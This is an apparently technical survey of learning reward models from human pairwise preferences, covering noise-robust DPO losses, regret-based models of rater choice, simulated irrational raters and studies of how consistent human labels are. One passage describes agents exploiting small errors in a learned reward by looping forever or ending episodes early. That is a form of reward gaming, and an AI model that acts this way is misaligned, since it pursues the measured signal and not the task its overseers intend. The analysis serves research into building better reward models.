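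The random-answer term has not become standard. Yuan and colleagues and Torne and colleagues don't include it in the losses they give for their reward models. It is also absent from the usual loss for language models, as set out in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026). Duan, Rong and colleagues criticise the usual approach for giving each response a single, overconfident score, and use a probability distribution instead. The `imitation` software library offers the random-answer term as an optional setting, `noise_prob`.

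Leaving it out may do little harm if errors are random and labels are plentiful. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless answer. Larger models still improved in the same pattern as with clean labels, although the paper's theory predicts that seeing this pattern takes more comparisons. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomly corrupting 25% of the labels reduced a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark from 84.3% to 80.4%.

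### Noise-robust losses

Researchers have changed the loss to give more protection against wrong labels. Many of their methods modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons using Bradley–Terry probabilities but no separate reward model. The next table shows four alternatives to the plain loss for a pair with a gap of 8, assuming 5% of labels are reversed. The pull is the rate at which the loss on a wrong label falls as the gap shrinks.

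| Loss | Cost of a correct label | Cost of a wrong label | Pull of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |
| Random-answer term | 0.05 | 2.99 | 0.006 |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | 0.40 | 7.60 | 0.95 |
| Debiased (rDPO) | −0.44 | 8.44 | 1.06 |
| Sigmoid | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0003 |

Label smoothing counts every label as 95% of a vote for the chosen segment and 5% of a vote for the other. This discourages extreme scores but does not undo the shrinkage that errors cause. Even if every label is correct, the loss is lowest at a score gap of 2.94, so smoothing imposes the same cap that the random-answer term removes.

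The debiased loss subtracts the expected effect of the wrong labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label as given}) - \varepsilon\,L(\text{label reversed})}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

and says that values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation. In the table, 95% of labels cost −0.44 and 5% cost 8.44, which averages out to the near-zero cost that clean labels would have. The correction therefore works on average over many labels, but each wrong label pulls slightly harder than before. The engineer also has to know the error rate. As $\varepsilon$ approaches one half the denominator approaches zero, and the correction breaks down.

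Nishimori and colleagues use symmetric losses, which don't require a known error rate. If $z$ is the gap in favour of the labelled winner, a loss $\ell$ is symmetric when $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is always the same constant, $K$. With a share $\varepsilon$ of labels reversed, the expected cost is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K.$$

With a symmetric loss, such as the sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^z)$, errors only rescale the loss and add a constant, so the same scores minimise it with or without them. However, a symmetric loss recovers only the order of the items, not the distances between them.

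One test used pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit was the better item, and the researchers reversed 30% of the labels. A model trained with the sigmoid loss ordered 80.9% of new pairs correctly, against 66.2% with the plain loss. The gain was smaller for language models. With 40% of the labels in the UltraFeedback dataset reversed, another model judged the trained model's answer better than a reference answer 60.7% of the time with the sigmoid loss and 55.5% with plain DPO. With no labels reversed, the figures were 63.3% and 60.3%, so more than half of the advantage remained without the added errors. The debiased loss did no better than plain DPO at 40%, although the researchers gave it the true error rate.

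### Errors that depend on the pair

The argument for symmetric losses assumes that the error rate doesn't depend on what the items contain. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because raters are more likely to mislabel two similar responses than two very different ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels according to response length, which created a bias towards shorter responses. With 20% or more of the labels reversed, a method that explicitly models noise did worse than plain DPO.

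Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the error rate vary from pair to pair. Their probability for the observed label is

$$(1 - \varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the Bradley–Terry probability and $\varepsilon_x$ is the error rate for that pair, which a second model estimates from features such as the length of the responses. If $\varepsilon_x$ is 0.05 for every pair, this is exactly the random-answer term from 2017.

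The researchers reversed 40% of the UltraFeedback labels, choosing pairs by their features, and trained a small language model on the result. With their method, the model predicted 70.8% of clean labels correctly, compared with 51.9% with plain DPO and 47.7% with the debiased loss. This test favours their method, because the reversals came from the same type of model that the method uses to find them. Real raters' errors may not follow that pattern.

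The method can also train the language model towards the answer that a rater rejected, if it estimates an error rate above one half for that pair. But a rater who really prefers shorter responses gives the same labels as one who misjudges long ones, so the comparisons alone aren't enough to determine whether to overrule the rater.

Filtering has a similar problem. Yuan and colleagues object that methods such as RIME treat differences in raters' criteria as noise. RIME uses an ensemble of reward models to judge which labels to trust, and the version they tested temporarily reverses any label to which the ensemble gives a probability below about 0.1%. Their own method combines several reward models, with weights that depend on the trajectory. It had the highest average score in each of their three sets of tasks, though not on every task.

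The random-answer term can also cause a minority's preference to be fitted as noise. Suppose 95 out of 100 raters always prefer clip A to clip B, and the other 5 always prefer B. The term predicts the same split when everyone overwhelmingly prefers A and a tenth of the answers are random. The fitted reward gap between the clips will therefore grow until some other constraint stops it, even though none of the raters has made a mistake.

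## When a choice between segments does not reflect summed reward

The 2017 formula scores a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards of its steps. The reward model predicts raters' answers badly when they have good reasons to prefer the clip with the lower sum, and also when no way of scoring clips would fit their answers. In the first case, the rater has a consistent utility and the engineer has the wrong formula for it. A better formula for scoring clips will not help in the second case, because the rater has no consistent utility.

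### A clip that ends badly

Suppose clips A and B both start with the hopper in the same steady position. In A it lunges forward, collects a reward of 5 and is tipping onto its face when the clip ends. In B it hops more slowly, collects 3 and ends upright. The formula predicts that raters will pick A 88% of the time. A sensible rater picks B, because the hopper in A is about to lose more than the 2 extra points it gained.

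Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let $V$ be the value of a position, meaning the total reward that the best possible hopper could still collect from there. If actions have certain outcomes, then

$$\text{regret} = V_{\text{start}} - \Big(\sum r + V_{\text{end}}\Big).$$

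The two models use the same logistic curve and differ only in what they put into it:

$$P_{\text{return}}(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\Big(\sum r_1 - \sum r_2\Big), \qquad P_{\text{regret}}(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1).$$

The next table gives invented values for A and B and adds a clip, C, in which the hopper starts off stumbling and does as well as it can from there.

| Clip | Start value | Reward in clip | End value | Reward plus end value | Regret |
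|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 11 | 16 | 4 |
| B | 20 | 3 | 16 | 19 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 0 |

With regret, the model predicts that raters will pick B over A 95% of the time.

The fifth column shows a third possibility, which Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, call the bootstrapped return. This is the reward in the clip plus the reward the rater expects after it, and it does not account for the starting position. Summed reward ranks the clips A-B-C, bootstrapped return B-A-C, and regret C-B-A. Each ranking is transitive, so a rater who follows any one of them has a consistent utility, and an engineer who assumes a different one will mistake some of the rater's consistent choices for errors.

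When outcomes involve luck, Knox and colleagues add up regret step by step:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V(s_t) - Q(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Here $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and behaving as well as possible afterwards. Under this definition, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins, whereas a comparison by summed reward would favour the winning ticket. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and on how the engineer asks.

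### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out which model describes people better. They taught the participants a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep costs $50. Each move costs $1 on plain road and $2 on brick, while a coin adds $1 and a roadblock subtracts $1. The participants each drove the van before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips.

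The researchers dropped 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences. The table shows how well each model predicted them, measured by average cross-entropy loss on held-out answers.

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 |
| Summed reward | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
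| Separate weights for start value, reward and end value | 0.548 |

Regret predicts choices clearly better than summed reward, but no model predicts them very well, partly because a "same" answer has a loss of at least 0.693 under every model. Assuming that a constant share of answers is random, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved none of the three fitted models.

The last row is the most informative. When its weights are scaled so that reward has a weight of 1, the end value has a weight of 0.94 and the start value −0.53. Both would be 0 if people chose by summed reward, and they would be 1 and −1 if people chose by regret. People therefore gave the van's final position almost the full weight that regret implies, but gave its starting position only about half.

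Some features of the design favoured regret. The researchers chose many pairs because the two models disagree on them, so the difference in loss would probably be smaller for ordinary pairs. The participants also knew the rewards exactly, whereas the hopper contractors had a sentence or two of instructions. But the researchers also designed the game to make bad moves easy to spot and the best moves hard to find, which made regret difficult to judge.

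The experiment is much weaker evidence about how many raters lack a consistent utility, because the filters removed 65% of the participants. People who answer erratically were presumably among the most likely to be removed.

### Fitting regret as if it were reward

An engineer who fits the 2017 formula to raters who judge by regret will not see the mismatch in the loss. Regret is also a sum over steps, and each step's term depends only on the state and the action, which are the network's inputs. The network can therefore fit these raters perfectly, but the numbers it learns are not rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that these numbers approximate the optimal advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for every other.

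This mistake can be harmless. If the network learned the advantage exactly, an agent that maximised its sum would behave just as well as one trained on the true reward. It would also learn faster, because every bad move would be penalised immediately instead of many steps later. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be why the summed-reward formula works so well in practice even though it describes people's choices poorly.

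Small errors in the learned reward cause problems in tasks that can end early, because comparisons don't fix the zero point of the reward. Suppose the best action in each state should score 0, but the network gives it 0.1. An agent that can go round in a loop will do so forever, collecting 0.1 per step. If the network gives −0.1, the agent will look for the quickest way to end the episode, even if the task is to keep going.

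Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 training runs on 90 small grid worlds. They compared agents that treated the learned function as a reward with agents that took the action it scored highest. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better. Adding clips that continue after an episode ends, with zero reward for each extra step, brought the best action's score closer to zero but didn't remove the bias. Fixed-length episodes, which Christiano and colleagues used, avoid the bias.

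With about 18 to 90 preferences from the van data, Knox and colleagues got near-optimal driving more often by fitting regret than by fitting summed reward. With about 180 or more, both models always produced near-optimal driving. But the researchers had collected a second batch of labels specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that batch, it produced driving worse than random movement.

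Regret is hard to compute because the engineer needs to know the best possible behaviour under a reward that the network is still learning, and that behaviour changes with every update. Knox and colleagues approximated regret for a reward with six components. Doing the same for a neural network that scores video is much harder.

### When perfect raters say too little

Thurstone's law uses the rater's inconsistency as its unit of measurement. Summed reward also depends on that inconsistency for its scale, and Knox and colleagues give an example. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The agent should gamble if a win is worth 11, because the gamble is then worth 0.5 on average, but not if a win is worth 9, because the average is then −0.5.

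A rater who judges by summed reward and never errs will rank the clips win, safe, lose whether a win is worth 11 or 9, so the engineer cannot learn from any number of these labels whether the agent should gamble. A rater who judges by regret and never errs will prefer both gambling clips to the safe one if a win is worth 11, and the safe clip to both if it is worth 9. Knox and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons of every pair, regret-based labels are always enough to identify the best behaviour, with or without noise.

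It is unclear whether people judge this way when luck is involved. A rater would have to see no difference between the clip that won 11 and the clip that lost 10.

### Raters look ahead from what they know

The regret model assumes that a rater can recognise the best available behaviour. *SP3O* (2026) argues that this requires a lot of knowledge, and instead assumes that raters can tell how the agent they are watching is likely to continue.

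The difference matters because the agent improves. Early in training, a rater who has seen the hopper fall every time it leans will expect A's ending to lead to a fall, and will choose a slow, safe clip instead. Once the hopper has learned to catch itself, the same rater may choose A. These choices look inconsistent because the rater's forecast has changed, even though their goal hasn't.

Forecasts also differ between people, so two raters who want the same thing from the hopper can disagree about a clip. Marklund and Van Roy show that when people choose by bootstrapped return, one can still infer their goals, whatever they believe about the future. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same model of choice, with separate terms for the reward inside the clip and the reward the rater anticipates.

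### Clips that start in different places

Raters who only partly correct for the starting position will favour clips with a head start. Suppose the van drives perfectly over plain road in two clips, but starts ten cells closer to the destination in one of them. Each clip has a regret of zero and a summed reward of −3, so the regret and summed-reward models both predict an even split. But the weights fitted to the van data predict that people will pick the clip with the head start about 80% of the time.

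Unlike regret, this error is not easily expressed as a sum over steps, because it depends on the position where the clip began. The network has to spread it over the steps that followed, which makes ordinary behaviour in good positions look better than it is. Showing raters pairs of clips with the same starting position removes the effect, because the start value cancels. An engineer can arrange this in a simulator by resetting the robot, but it is harder with clips taken from whatever the agent was doing.

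### Clips too short to read

The shorter a clip is, the more its merit depends on what happens after it ends. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal. Two clips of two steps each have a summed reward of −2, although one agent walks towards the goal and the other walks away. The formula gives each clip a 50% chance of being chosen, but almost every rater would readily choose the one in which the agent walks towards the goal.

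Ranking two full runs by regret gives the same result as ranking them by summed reward if they start in the same position, continue to the end of the task and involve no luck. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories for this reason, even though this makes it harder to work out which steps deserve credit.

A clip can also be too short for the rater to tell a hop from the start of a fall. The rater may then answer at random despite having a well-defined utility for hopping. An easy way to check is to show the same two clips with an extra second at the end. If the answers become stable, the original clips were too short.

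### Raters who weigh the last moments most

A rater who remembers the end of a clip best may give its last steps the most weight. This can look just like concern about the future, since both make a rater prefer clips that end well. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) model this weighting in *B-Pref* by giving a step $k$ places before the end of the clip a weight of $0.9^k$. In a 25-step Atari clip, the first step would count 8% as much as the last, and the last ten steps would carry 70% of the total weight.

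Such a rater ranks all clips by one number, so the preferences are transitive. But the 2017 network has no input for a step's position in the clip, so it has to give a stumble the same reward at the beginning as at the end. It can only fit an average of the values the rater gives them.

To separate recency from foresight, an engineer needs clips that end with a bad moment but lead to a good outcome. Knox and colleagues describe a car that escapes a crash by scraping along a wall. A rater who overweights the last moments will rate a clip ending with the scrape poorly, while one who looks ahead will prefer it to a clip that ends with the car unharmed but still speeding towards the wall.

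### Simulated irrational raters

B-Pref was an early attempt to test reward learning against imperfect raters without paying for real ones. Lee and colleagues started with a program that always picks the clip with the higher summed reward and changed one thing at a time:

| Simulated rater | Change |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Chooses with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its answers |
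| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips score too low |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the scores are close |
| Myopic | Gives later steps more weight |

The experiments trained agents on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks, with ten runs for each combination. Wrong labels did the most obvious damage, and both algorithms tested often performed poorly with the stochastic and mistaken raters. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, ties and skipped questions led to better results than an answer to every pair.

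All five raters start from the summed reward. None takes account of what happens after the clip ends, and none can produce a majority cycle. An algorithm that copes with all five can therefore handle the noise and recency they simulate, but this is little evidence that it can handle raters who look ahead, and no evidence that it can handle raters who have no single ranking. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their raters may not individually match real behaviour and suggest combining them, but a combination of these five would still leave out both cases.

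### Newer tests with real people

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to choose between segments according to a given formula. They used the delivery game again, with a control group for each experiment.

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's summed reward, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but both displays moved people's choices significantly towards the matching model. This is only a proof of concept, because an engineer who could display the true reward would not need to learn it.

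The second experiment needs no such knowledge when people give their answers. The researchers taught ten people to calculate summed reward and another ten to calculate regret, then had each person judge 50 pairs. Both groups followed their training. But labels from the summed-reward group led to comparatively poor reward functions, so a closer match between rater and formula does not guarantee a better result. When people moved to a new game after training, only the summed-reward group still showed an effect. The researchers suspect that learning regret and then a new game was too tiring. Simply rewording the question also shifted answers in the intended direction, but the shift was significant only in some settings.

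These results complicate the first diagnosis, because people who had learned the same game with the same payoffs used different standards depending on the screen, the training and the question. If an engineer changes the question's wording halfway through a project, the two halves of the data may contradict each other even if every rater was consistent.

However, people do not always follow a displayed reward total. In a study reported in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot clips with each clip's total reward printed above it, to guide them when the choice was close. For pairs like the one the paper illustrates, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total, because the robot in the other looked clumsy or took an indirect route. The volunteers may have wanted something that the "true" reward left out, in which case neither regret nor recency is needed to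 explain their choice.

### What "can't tell" answers contain

Like Christiano and colleagues, both teams that ran the delivery experiments discarded every "can't tell" answer, so their findings apply only to pairs that people felt able to judge.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, argue that many of these answers are informative. They distinguish answers caused by a confused rater or an unclear question from answers given by a rater who understands both clips and finds that each is better in a way that matters, as when one car is faster and the other safer.

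In the second case, forcing people to answer may create the inconsistency that the engineer then has to model. Drago and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Tversky and Shafir, in which people put off a decision more often when the options conflicted. They also cite a 2022 study by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, in which people who were allowed to defer chose more consistently than people who had to choose.

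Their model gives each clip one utility per objective and allows four answers. Let $\delta$ be the list of differences between two clips, with one entry for each of $d$ objectives. Each answer gets a score:

- First clip better: $\tfrac12 \sum_i \delta_i$
- Second clip better: $-\tfrac12 \sum_i \delta_i$
- Equally good: $\alpha$
- Incomparable: $\gamma\sqrt{d}\,\text{std}(\delta) + \beta$

The probability of an answer is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. The standard deviation, std, is large when the objectives favour different segments. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how readily the rater answers "incomparable" or "equally good", and $\gamma$ describes how sensitive the rater is to conflict between objectives. With one objective and without those two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

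The next table compares hopper clips on distance and stability, with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

| Distance, stability | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3, +3 | 88% | 0.2% | 7% | 4% |
| 0, 0 | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| +4, −4 | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |

In the last two rows the differences add up to zero, so both pairs are ties under a scalar reward. If the engineer deletes the "incomparable" answers, they lose most of the evidence that distinguishes the two rows. The few answers left in the last row split evenly and look like guesses.

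The extra information has limits. With two objectives, perfect data identify both, except for which is which and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, the data still determine their sum, but infinitely many sets of individual objectives fit equally well. The engineer also has to know how many objectives there are, and the fitting can settle on a solution that isn't the best one.

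Drago and colleagues set confusion aside and model only conflict. This is risky for the pendulum task, where contractors couldn't tell which segment was better because the pendulum was off the screen. The fitted model would represent those answers as a trade-off that the contractors weren't making. A longer clip or a better camera angle should resolve confusion but not conflict.

Slightly improving one clip helps distinguish conflict from a tie. If A and B are equally good, a noticeably better copy of A should beat B. If the choice involves conflict, the rater will probably still hesitate, like a child who cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony even when a bell is added to the bicycle.

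### Telling a wrong formula from a missing utility

A reward model may fit poorly because the rater's choices are intransitive, or because they are consistent but don't follow summed reward. A better test leaves out the network and fits a separate score to each clip. One rater judges every pair among a few clips many times. If some set of scores matches the majority choice for every pair, the rater has a consistent ranking of those clips, and any failure of the network lies in how it computes a clip's score from its steps. If the majority choices form a cycle, no formula that gives each clip a single number can reproduce them, whether it uses reward, regret or recency.

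Six clips make 15 pairs. Repeating each pair 37 times is enough to detect a 70% majority four times in five, but it requires 555 judgements from one person. That is not far short of the 700 labels that were enough for a robot task. Only which clip the majority prefers in each pair counts here, because an ambiguous clip can distort the percentages.

If the rater passes, the engineer can look for the missing ingredient:

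| Change to the clips | If the rater looks ahead | If the rater overweights the last moments | If the rater credits head starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show what happens next | Summed reward predicts better | The new last moments dominate | Little change |
| Use the same starting position | Little change | Little change | Summed reward predicts better |
| End on a setback that leads somewhere good | Prefers the clip | Marks the clip down | Little change |

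A rater whose choices between short clips form a cycle has no consistent utility for those clips, but may well have one for the behaviour they show, such as hopping. Suppose a rater compares clips by the reward inside them unless one ending is obviously better, in which case the better ending wins. This is a lexicographic semiorder, like the employer's rule for job applicants. Clips A, B and C contain rewards of 5, 4 and 3, and their endings lead to later rewards of 10, 12 and 14. If the rater overlooks differences of up to 3 between endings, A beats B and B beats C on reward, but C beats A on its ending. If the clips were long enough to include the later rewards, their totals would be 15, 16 and 17, and the same rater would easily rank C first, B second and A third.

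## How consistent non-expert preference labels are

Most preference labels are single answers to unconnected pairs, so researchers can't check whether a rater answers the same pair the same way twice, or whether the rater's choices among three items form a loop. They therefore usually publish agreement instead, which is how often two raters give the same answer.

### Agreement between raters

The older figures mostly concern chatbot answers. *MindTailor* (2026) reports that in MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark, two people gave the same label about 63% of the time when a tie counted as a label, and about 81% of the time when neither chose a tie. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites papers from 2023 and 2024 for a disagreement rate of about 25%. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) uses a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It reports a kappa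 of 0.268 for MultiPref, which has roughly 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which has roughly 12,000.

Agreement also depends on what raters are asked to judge. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56.0% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. In *AlignDiff* (2023), raters of simulated behaviour agreed well on most attributes but less well on the more abstract attribute of "humanness".

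None of these figures separates disagreement from inconsistency. The 81% for MT-Bench means two people gave opposite answers 19% of the time. By the formula from the first section, the persistent disagreement between raters (τ) could then be anything from 0, if noise caused every conflict, to 0.38, if every rater were perfectly consistent.

### When the same person answers twice

*Consistency is Key* (2023) reports an experiment in which 16 crowdworkers labelled 200 texts twice, two weeks apart. Two different people gave the same label 66.7% of the time, and one person repeated their own label 74.2% of the time. Raters' disagreement with themselves (25.8%) could therefore account for about three quarters of their disagreement with each other (33.3%). The raters assigned categories such as "offensive" rather than making pairwise choices. The researchers also picked texts on which earlier raters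 had disagreed, so agreement rates would probably be higher for ordinary texts.

Few studies report how often raters agree with themselves. The same researchers searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that did.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own earlier questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few pairs that gap could be due to chance. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other answer.

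Inconsistency on this scale limits how well any reward model can score. Suppose people can choose only one answer or the other, and depart from their usual choice equally often on every pair. If they repeat 73.9% of their choices, each choice matches their usual one about 85% of the time. A model that always predicted each person's usual choice would therefore be right on only about 85% of the labels. The researchers' model correctly predicted 72.8% of the "much better" labels, so it was closer to the limit than a comparison with 100% suggests.

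The closest evidence for robot clips comes from *FARPLS* (2024), which tested a labelling system on 42 people, most of whom knew little about robotics. Each person compared 105 different pairs of clips of a robot arm moving objects, plus 10 repeats of pairs they had already judged. The 21 people who saw only the two videos side by side repeated their answer 79% of the time. The other 21 repeated theirs 89% of the time, using an interface that also highlighted events such as collisions, showed how unusual each clip was, and suggested a break after an inconsistent answer. The study can't separate the effects of these additions.

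| Material | Time between answers | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Robot clips, plain interface | Same session | 79% |
| Robot clips, aided interface | Same session | 89% |
| Pairs of chatbot answers | Three days | 68% |
| Categories for difficult texts | Two weeks | 74% |

If each answer is independently wrong with the same probability, a 21% reversal rate on repeated pairs implies an error rate of about 12%, and an 11% reversal rate implies about 6%. People with the plain interface took about 12 seconds per pair. The hopper contractors averaged 3 to 5 seconds, but their clips were very short.

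### Contradictory ratings in published datasets

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), examines two existing datasets for self-contradiction. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the general name for training on labels like these. In PRISM, people talk to chatbots and score the replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100.

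One person's scores for two very similar prompts were counted as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. In one PRISM case, a user said hello and the chatbot offered to help. The user scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Not all of these pairs are contradictions. The PRISM search matched prompts, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs also had identical replies. In the others, the person may have liked one reply better. The PluriHarms figure covers only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected different scores for four of them, such as a pair in which one prompt asked for more graphic detail. In the other three, which made the same request in different words, a person's two scores differed by more than 15 points 29.2% of the time and by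 more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

An appendix gives a much higher figure for PRISM. Of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% were at least 15 points apart. The paper does not explain why this differs from the 19.9%.

Some of the variation was systematic. Two prompts about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems made the same request in different words, but their average scores were 79.6 and 64.7. One person scored them 100 and 0. Adding raters would not remove this kind of shift, because the wording affects the average.

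Ghafouri and colleagues then tried to explain 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all the same:

- They called 25 of them non-attitudes, answers from people who have no opinion on the matter. The greeting is one.
- They called 14 constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
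- They attributed 4 to problems with the task, such as careless reading, and 1 to a genuine but unsettled opinion.

The researchers chose only inconsistent cases and classified them by their own reading of the content, so the shares don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. If inconsistent raters really are more lenient, their errors will pull the pooled scores down instead of cancelling out.

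However, this comparison uses the looser measure from the first section. Here, it compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary within random selections of that person's scores. A careful rater who gives a mild prompt about self-harm 20 and a dangerous one 90 will look less consistent than someone who gives both 90, and will also have a lower average. At least part of the 13.2 points could come from raters who draw finer distinctions.

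To see whether this affects decisions, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that removing the less consistent raters flipped the result for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, they count 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but they don't explain how these counts produce 18.6%.

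The study provides little direct evidence about pairwise choices, because someone who scores a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next may still prefer it to a rude reply every time. The researchers did not retrain a reward model, and they say whether filtering or reweighting the raters would improve one is an open question.

### Do the contradictions matter?

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss several objections, including that a richer noise model, with separate parameters for raters and items, could account for the inconsistencies. They reply that an answer with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from an answer that depends on the wording. A model can also learn the effect of wording only if its dataset contains the same request in different words, and few datasets do.

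There is good evidence that average preferences in large datasets are stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests how people feel about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its labels into random halves and compared the preferences estimated from each half. The reliability was 0.966 or higher. But a wording effect that most raters share would not average out. It would appear in both halves, so high reliability does not rule it out.

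Inattention is a simpler explanation, and it may explain some of the contradictions. People were more consistent with the aided robot interface, which suggests that they miss details or lose concentration in ways that a better task can prevent. But Ghafouri and colleagues counter that the contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the content and the wording. They also found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of a rater's inconsistency in PluriHarms, so an engineer could not use those traits to screen raters in advance.

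The researchers concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they affect trained models. They also accept that human preferences may matter less if developers rely more on rewards that a program can verify.

### Experts and non-experts

Expertise doesn't guarantee agreement. MultiPref has labels from two crowdworkers and two screened experts for each of its 10,461 pairs. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that the two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time.

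Jha then looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs. Noise could produce a similar figure even if experts and crowdworkers had the same taste. Suppose all four raters have the same preferences and each picks their usual winner 80% of the time, with no ties. Both groups will then be unanimous on 46% of pairs, and they will choose opposite winners in 11% of those. To show that expert and popular taste differ, one would have to compare the 9.2% with the rate for two separate pairs of crowdworkers.

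Three AI judges all agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, which is some evidence that the two groups differ. The experts may have had different standards, or their labels may have been noisier.

Jha's ranking of the six chatbots in MultiPref was the same with either group's labels. With ten chatbots, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would change place. Jha suspects that the choice of raters affects reward models more than it affects rankings, because reward models learn from individual pairs rather than from averages for each chatbot, but did not test this.

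*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares trained in-house annotators with a second group on 209 pairs. The groups gave the same label to 70% of pairs and opposite winners to 4.5%. In the other 25% or so, one group saw a difference in quality and the other did not.

Non-experts' labels for clips can closely match experts' when the non-experts get clear instructions and inaccurate labels are filtered out. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) recruited about 100 crowdworkers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. They showed the workers five worked examples and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on a small expert-labelled set. In a driving task where a car turns left, the remaining labels matched the researchers' own 98% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how well untrained people's labels would match without filtering.

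The crowdworkers' labels were good enough to train on. Across three driving tasks, agents trained on them succeeded 71% of the time on average, compared with 63% for synthetic labels and 70% for a carefully designed reward. Each result comes from only three runs.

### Why there are few counts of loops

There are few published counts of circular triads in human reward-model labels. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) recommends checking triads because, unlike repeated comparisons, they can reveal an inconsistent rater in a single session. But most label sets aren't structured to allow this check. MultiPref has only two answers to each prompt, and a triad needs three. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, and the version of HelpSteer2 that Jha examined contains averaged scores without the raters' identities.

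Some datasets contain closed triads but cannot show a loop. When a rater ranks several answers and an engineer splits the ranking into pairs, those pairs are always transitive. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) describes OpenAI's training data as produced this way.

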